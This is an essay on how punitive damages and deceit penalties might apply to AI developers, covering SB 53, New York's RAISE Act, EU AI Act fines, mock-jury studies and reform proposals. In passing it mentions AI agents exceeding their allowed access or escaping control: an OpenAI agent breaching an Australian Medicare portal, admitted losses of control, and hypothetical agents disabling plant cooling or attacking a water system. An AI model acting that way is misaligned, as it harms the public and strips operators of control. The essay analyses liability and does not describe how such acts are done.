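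The New York legislature modeled the final version of its RAISE Act largely on SB 53. It includes a similar ban on materially false or misleading statements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

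The European Union's AI Act is narrower in one respect, because its fines for misleading information apply only to what a company tells the authorities. But the fines can be far larger. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a request. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

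| Law | State of mind | Maximum for a large company | Enforcer | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No intent needed; exception for statements both made in good faith and reasonable | $1 million per violation | California Attorney General | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The ban does not mention knowledge or intent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | New York Attorney General | January 1, 2027 |
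| EU AI Act, Article 101 (general-purpose models) | Intent or negligence | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission | August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 (replies to national authorities and certification bodies) | None specified, but intent or negligence affects the fine | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | National authorities | August 2, 2025 |

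These laws have hardly been tested. A watchdog group has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which OpenAI denies, but there is no sign yet of a penalty. The title page of the California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, not SB 53. But the state can base an unfair-competition claim on a breach of another law, so SB 53 could still become part of the case.

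SB 53 may help private plaintiffs more through the records it creates than through its penalties. The forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law protects employees who report serious dangers or violations and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. Under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, these reports must reach the developer's officers and directors at least once a quarter. Records of those reports could supply the proof of senior knowledge that section 3294(b) of the Civil Code requires.

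### Should a $1 million maximum hold down a punitive award?

The third guidepost compares a punitive award with the civil penalties for similar misconduct. Suppose a developer falsely tells California that outside experts have confirmed its agents cannot take over industrial equipment. One of the agents disables the cooling system at a chemical plant, causing an explosion that kills a worker. The plant's owner would not have used the agent without the experts' approval. A jury awards the worker's family $8 million in compensation and $32 million in punitive damages. The maximum penalty under SB 53 for one false statement is $1 million.

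The developer would argue that a $1 million maximum gave it no fair notice of a $32 million punishment. It could add that California's lawmakers chose that figure deliberately. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the exception for statements made in good faith. If judges upheld awards many times larger, juries could in effect restore a level of punishment the legislature had rejected. In *Gore* and *State Farm*, the Supreme Court treated small statutory fines as a sign that the punitive awards were excessive.

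The family would answer that the penalty is for the statement, whether or not anyone dies. Lawmakers also had to set a maximum for a wide range of conduct, including careless statements by people who believed them, so the figure is a poor measure of a deliberate lie that led to a death. If the facts supported it, the family could propose manslaughter as a better comparison, as Justice Gillette did in *Williams*. The Attorney General's exclusive right to collect the penalty also doesn't suggest that lawmakers wanted to limit what a jury could award an injured person under ordinary tort law.

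The maximum penalty also depends on how many violations are counted. If the developer repeated the claim in ten documents, the maximum might be $10 million. The choice of statute can matter just as much. The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $7,500 a day for 15 days, but the ruling that opened the case also cited a statute with a maximum of $100,000 per offense, which would have allowed $1.5 million over the same period.

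The family has the better argument in this example, because the award is only four times its compensation and the lie contributed to a death. The developer's argument would be much stronger if the lie had cost a customer $200,000 and physically injured no one. The Court in *Gore* was concerned with whether a company had fair notice of the punishment it might face, and a company that lies about a financial matter has little reason to expect one many times the statutory maximum. Even then, a court would compare the award with that maximum but would not be bound by it.

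Most current disputes would not involve SB 53. It defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would normally fall outside that definition. A closer comparison would be a consumer-protection penalty, such as the $2,500 per violation that California seeks from OpenAI, and the total would depend on the number of violations. A plaintiff might cite the EU's larger fines, but a foreign law is weak evidence of what an American state will punish.

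### Delay, refusal and falsehood

A company can keep information from a regulator by handing it over late, openly refusing to provide it, or giving a false account. Only a false account is deceit in itself. Delay can become deceit if the company had a duty to disclose and kept quiet to mislead someone, or if it said something untrue in the meantime. An open refusal usually leaves the regulator aware that information is missing.

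California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI mainly of refusing to give him information. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to Xinhua, Bonta served it on September 30, less than seven weeks before he sued. In his complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation by refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

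Even if Bonta's description is accurate, it does not show that OpenAI lied to him. A company can object to a subpoena it considers too broad, and the state can ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. Investigators can see where documents are redacted. OpenAI also admitted the 80-odd losses of control to Bonta's office, which a company trying to deceive him would probably not have done. The allegation would be much more serious if OpenAI had certified that its answers were complete while withholding incidents it knew about.

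Destroying documents would also be more serious than refusing to produce them. On August 3, attorneys general from 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, including any staff complaints about inadequate safeguards. In their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they warned that a court could impose sanctions if evidence disappeared, but they did not accuse OpenAI of having destroyed any. After receiving the letter, OpenAI would have trouble explaining any loss of those records as routine deletion.

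Australia's complaint is about delay. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

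How bad the delay looks depends on when OpenAI found out. If its staff discovered the breach in September while reviewing old logs and told the government within days, the failure was in monitoring. If they knew in June and waited, that would suggest disregard for the people whose data the portal held, and possibly a breach of a duty to report. To show deceit, Australia would need further evidence, such as a July or August statement that no government system was affected, approved by someone who knew about the portal.

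A patient whose data the agent took in June could not blame the later silence for the breach, but she might blame it for harm that followed, for example if criminals used her details in August and an earlier warning would have let her protect herself.

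## Does punishing deceit discourage developers from studying dangers?

In most of the cases so far, the strongest evidence against a company came from its own files. Monsanto's emails about Roundup existed because its scientists had considered the danger and written about it. An AI developer that studied those cases might decide to run fewer safety tests or keep fewer records of them. If punishing deceit had that effect, it could leave the public less safe.

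### What happened at General Motors

Viscusi (2015) argues in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that the car industry has already reacted this way. In the 1970s and 1980s, the big American carmakers calculated what safety improvements would cost and how many deaths they would prevent. Plaintiffs' lawyers later showed such calculations to juries. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors (GM). A GM memo had put the benefit of preventing fatal fuel-tank fires at about $2.20 per new car, and the plaintiffs said moving the tank would have cost $8.59.

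By 2014 GM seems to have stopped making such calculations. That year it recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch that had caused at least 13 deaths. Viscusi found no mention of a safety study in the 315-page report GM commissioned on the failure. GM had told officials to avoid the word "defect". At safety meetings, managers would agree that someone should act even though everyone understood that nobody would, a practice known as the "GM nod".

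Viscusi's explanation is plausible, but he infers it from the order of events, and GM had other reasons to avoid the word "defect", such as the cost of a recall. The Malibu memo is also a poor example of a jury punishing careful study, because a sound analysis would have favored moving the tank. GM had valued a life at about $200,000. Using $7 million instead, a typical estimate among economists around the time of the trial, Viscusi calculates that moving the tank would have been worth $77 a car, about nine times what it would have cost.

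### When it pays not to look

Whether a developer gains by staying ignorant of a danger depends on what it would do if it found one. Suppose a developer sells an AI system that controls the chlorine in public swimming pools, and thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the system has a fault that could poison swimmers. A test that would find any fault costs $1 million. If the developer sold a faulty system, it would expect to pay $40 million in compensation. If it sold the system knowing of the fault, it would expect to pay another $40 million in punitive damages.

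| Choice | Average cost if a repair costs $10 million | Average cost if a repair costs $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the test | $4 million | $4 million |
| Test, and repair any fault | $2 million | $6 million |
| Test, and sell the system even if it is faulty | $9 million | $9 million |

A developer minimizes its costs by testing when the repair is cheap and skipping the test when the repair is expensive, perhaps because it would delay the launch by months. Punitive damages are only part of the reason to skip the test, because a developer that plans to ignore the result has little use for it anyway. But many tests also help improve a product, and the risk of punishment makes them less attractive.

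Courts can weaken this incentive by treating a deliberate failure to test as reckless, as they did with Monsanto in *Hardeman*. In the pool example with the expensive repair, suppose a jury might also award $40 million in punitive damages for avoiding the test. Testing and repairing would then cost less than skipping the test if the chance of that award exceeded one half. But willful blindness requires proof of suspicion, so a developer that never wrote down its suspicions would be hard to catch.

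Legislatures can also require tests. A drug company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so it can't avoid studying the drug's dangers.

A developer that tests its system can avoid a charge of deceit by telling customers what it found. If the pool developer warns operators that the system sometimes adds too much chlorine, its test report will match its public statements.

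Good records can also help a company defend itself. In its brief for Tesla, the Washington Legal Foundation points out that the Florida Supreme Court in *Wolmer* credited Chrysler for testing its car and correcting some of the problems. The National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) advises AI companies to keep thorough records of safety reviews and to close the gap between what they tell users and what they know, which is the opposite of what GM did.

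### How mock jurors treat a company that weighed the risk

Viscusi also tested whether jurors punish a company for analyzing a risk before accepting it. His first experiment, reported in 2000, had 489 jury-eligible participants, and a follow-up had 206. Participants read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million, or $400 a car, on a safer electrical system, but did not. The courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation, and the carmaker had changed its later designs. Participants then read standard instructions on punitive damages and decided whether to award any and how much. Different groups read different versions of the story.

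| What the carmaker had done | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no analysis, and thought any risk was insignificant | 85% | $1 million |
| Made an analysis that valued each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Made an analysis that valued each life at $3 million, the federal regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Ignored a staff engineer's analysis | 89% | $3 million |
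| Made an analysis, and explained how similar ones had led to safer cars | 76% | $1 million |

The carmaker that used the regulator's figure received the largest punishment, even though the safer system was not worth its cost by that figure. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million gave participants a starting point they felt they had to exceed. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, was not surprised by the hostility after the Ford Pinto controversy, in which Ford had used a similar analysis to reject an $11 safety change.

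These results only partly support the incentive objection. The typical award was lower when the carmaker had made no analysis, but 85 percent of participants still wanted to punish it. Explaining why it made such analyses helped the carmaker about as much as not having made one.

Each analysis in the experiments also put a dollar value on human life, and none of the carmakers lied about what it had found. Jurors might react similarly to a memo that weighed expected deaths against the cost of delaying a chatbot. But a report that the chatbot failed 12 of 300 safety tests contains no such trade-off, so the experiments provide little evidence of how jurors would react to it.

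### How outrage becomes a sum of money

*Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) studied how people turn anger at a company into a sum of money. The study recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave each of them ten short cases about people injured by products. Compensation was $200,000 in every case. One group rated how outrageous the company's behavior was, from 0 to 6. A second group rated how severely the company should be punished, on the same scale, and a third set punitive damages in dollars.

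The researchers then drew answers at random to form simulated juries of 12, and took the middle answer as each jury's verdict. The correlation between sets of juries, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollars. People largely agreed about which companies had behaved worst, but had no shared idea of how much money a given rating should translate to.

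Awards also depended on the severity of the injury and the size of the company, neither of which was related to how outrageous people found the conduct. The average award rose from $727,599 to $1,171,251 when the injury was worse. Large companies had to pay an average of $1,009,994, and medium-sized ones $526,398. Both results point to larger awards against a large AI developer whose product causes a serious injury.

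Discussion tends to raise awards. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a study in which about 3,000 people deliberated in groups of six. In 27 percent of cases, the group's award was at least as high as the highest sum any member had favored beforehand. In a case about a badly built yacht, the median award rose from $450,000 among individuals to $1 million among juries.

Sunstein also reports that people did not award more when a wrong was harder to detect. Many economists think they should, because deterring a company that usually escapes detection takes a larger penalty. Viscusi calculates that if GM had only a 1 in 10 chance of being caught over the ignition switch, the right penalty for 13 deaths would have been $1.18 billion. The government fined it $35 million. This reasoning is a good argument for punishing concealment heavily, but jurors who punish out of outrage are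 unlikely to apply it. Proof of a lie would probably increase their outrage, though Sunstein and colleagues did not test that separately.

### How far the experiments apply

Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticizes this body of research, noting that Exxon paid for much of it and then cited it while fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The funding doesn't make the findings wrong, and Vidmar bases his case on the methods. Participants usually read a short summary instead of sitting through a trial, and in several of the experiments most of what they read favored the plaintiff. He thinks this imbalance, rather than deliberation itself, might explain why groups raised their awards. Other studies found that jurors award less when the defense proposes its own figure.

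Real punitive awards are also rarer than the experiments might suggest. Vidmar and a colleague counted about 23 a year in Florida's state courts from 1989 to 1998. Just over 7 percent of them, fewer than two a year, were in product liability cases.

Judges also review jury decisions. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi reports that a sample of state judges made fewer errors than jurors in assessing damages. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how jurors might react to a developer's documents than of how much the developer would eventually pay. But a developer deciding whether to run a test may care more about a possible headline than about the likely result on appeal.

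### Developers that warn of catastrophe

Unlike cigarette makers, who denied for decades that their products were deadly, some leading AI developers openly say that their technology could be. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Such a warning makes it harder to accuse a company of hiding the danger, but easier to argue that it knew of the danger and went ahead anyway.

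The pool example shows how knowledge and disclosure work together. In each case the system had the fault, and it injured a swimmer.

| | The developer told pool operators | The developer did not tell them |
|---|---|---|
| It knew of the fault | No deceit. The warning proves knowledge, so selling the system without adequate precautions could be conscious disregard of safety | Deceit, if it called the system safe or had a duty to speak. Probably conscious disregard as well |
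| It did not know of the fault | It said it had not tested for such faults. No deceit, and probably only negligence unless it suspected a serious danger | Negligence at most, unless it deliberately avoided the test or falsely claimed to have run it |

A developer that knows of the fault is better off disclosing it. The warning removes the deceit factor and gives the operator a chance to prevent the injury, for example by installing a separate chlorine sensor. The warning does not fully protect the developer, because the swimmer never agreed to take the risk. Her lawyer could read the warning to the jury and ask why the developer sold the system at all.

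Plaintiffs may also use a developer's published research against it. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* discusses a suit by the insurer Nippon Life over ChatGPT giving legal advice. The article argues that OpenAI's publications on why its models confidently state falsehoods show that such failures were foreseeable. It applies the reasoning behind the verdicts against Meta to AI, and treats what a company built as more important than what it disclosed. A plaintiff could prove this theory of bad design without showing that OpenAI deceived anyone.

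General warnings should count for much less than specific ones. A parent who reads a statement about extinction doesn't learn that a chatbot might encourage self-harm, and the statement doesn't prove that the developer knew the chatbot would. The statement would be more relevant if an AI agent had escaped its operators' control and attacked a water system, because that is closer to what the signatories feared. Even then, it would be a weak defense against a claim of deceit if the developer had told the water company that its agents could not escape.

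A jury might still ask why a company builds something that it believes could kill everyone. Developers often answer that less careful competitors would build it anyway. California's test for malice usually requires despicable conduct, and a jury could accept this answer as a reason not to call the decision despicable, or reject it as an excuse that any company in a race could give. Judges could help by telling jurors to consider what the developer did after warning of the danger. If jurors treated a frank warning as a confession even when the developer then took serious precautions, companies would learn to stop giving warnings.

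### Do punitive damages discourage safety innovation?

Business groups make a broader objection. In its *Benavides* brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls large verdicts an "innovation tax". The plaintiffs had said that Tesla should have added further safeguards because it offered Autopilot. The Chamber argues that Tesla might therefore have faced less risk by offering no driver assistance at all. The Chamber also quotes Justice O'Connor, who warned in 1989 that the threat of enormous awards has "a detrimental effect on the research and development of new products".

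The evidence for this claim is fairly thin. The Washington Legal Foundation cites *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, in which Viscusi says excessive awards fall especially hard on new products with uncertain risks. It also cites a 1989 article in *Science* whose lead author, Richard Mahoney, was then chief executive of Monsanto. Neither brief measures how many safety features companies have abandoned because of punitive damages.

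The objection is also weaker when the punishment is for deceit. A carmaker worried about being sued over a design may have to change the car or drop a feature, but one worried about being sued for deceit can keep the feature and describe it accurately. Honest companies might still fear that a jury would mistake optimism for a lie. Requiring clear and convincing evidence of deceit, as California and Florida do, reduces that risk.

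### Weil's case for punishment without malice

Law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to award punitive damages much more broadly than current law allows. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that compensation cannot deter the worst AI disasters, because the damage could exceed what a developer or its insurer could pay, and in the extreme case nobody would be left to sue. He proposes punitive damages in smaller cases where the developer's conduct also created a risk of such a disaster. The plaintiff would not have to prove malice or recklessness.

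Suppose an AI agent causes $10 million in damage to a power company, and experts conclude that the same failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that risk is $100 million. If no other case would make the developer pay for it, Weil's reasoning would support about $100 million in punitive damages. If the experts had put the chance at 1 in 1,000, the figure would be $1 billion.

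Weil's proposal would largely solve the incentive problem, because a developer's punishment would depend on the risk it created and not on evidence of what it knew. A developer could not reduce the award by skipping a test, but it could make an award less likely by finding and repairing a fault. In theory, this would encourage safety research better than punishing only developers that knew of a danger.

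The practical difficulties are serious because, as the power company example shows, much depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. Jurors who ignore the chance of detection would probably find this calculation even harder, so judges or expert agencies might have to make it. *Williams* also bars punishment for harming people outside the lawsuit, which would include almost all the victims of the imagined disaster. A statute could give developers fair notice of the penalty, but it could not remove that constitutional limit. Weil's approach would also treat an honest developer and a lying one alike if they had created the same risk, unless the court added damages for the lie.

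### Safe harbors, privilege and disclosure

A less drastic reform would protect some safety research from use in court. Viscusi proposes a safe harbor for companies that analyze risks by the federal government's methods and use its value for a life, then $9.1 million. If the analysis showed that a safety feature was not worth its cost, the company could present it to the jury, but the plaintiff could not introduce it separately. A company would get no protection if it rejected a feature that its own analysis had shown to be worth the cost.

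This safe harbor would be difficult to apply to AI. Regulators have decades of crash data for cars, but they have no comparable federal method for estimating how often a chatbot will encourage self-harm or an agent will escape. Lawmakers would also need an exception for a developer that told customers the opposite of what its analysis found, because the safe harbor could otherwise exclude the best evidence that the developer lied.

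A privilege for internal safety reviews would have the same problem. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential requests for legal advice but not the underlying facts, so a developer can't hide a failed test by sending the results to its lawyers. A broader privilege could cover employees' discussions of what went wrong. Congress created one in 2005 for certain reports that hospitals make to patient safety organizations, but left the original medical records available to plaintiffs. A similar rule for AI could protect the staff's analysis of an incident but not the logs and test scores. Employees might speak more frankly, but plaintiffs could lose access to emails showing why managers ignored a result.

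Whistleblower protection encourages developers to test, and it does so without hiding evidence. If employees can safely report that a manager canceled a test to avoid the result, the developer is more likely to be punished for staying ignorant. In the pool example, that could raise the chance of punishment above one half, which would make testing cheaper than not testing. SB 53 already protects some employees who report serious dangers. However, if nobody proposed a test, employees have no cancellation to report.

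If every large developer had to run specified tests and publish the results, none could gain an advantage by staying ignorant of its models' dangers, and a false summary would be easier to expose. The rules would have to specify which tests to run, because developers left to choose could pick easy ones or publish vague descriptions. The rules would also need regular updates as models changed.

Lawmakers could add a narrow protection for developers that promptly publish the dangers they find and act on them. Federal courts already bar plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. A similar rule could bar plaintiffs from using prompt publication to prove malice, but still let them use anything the developer knew earlier and did not disclose.
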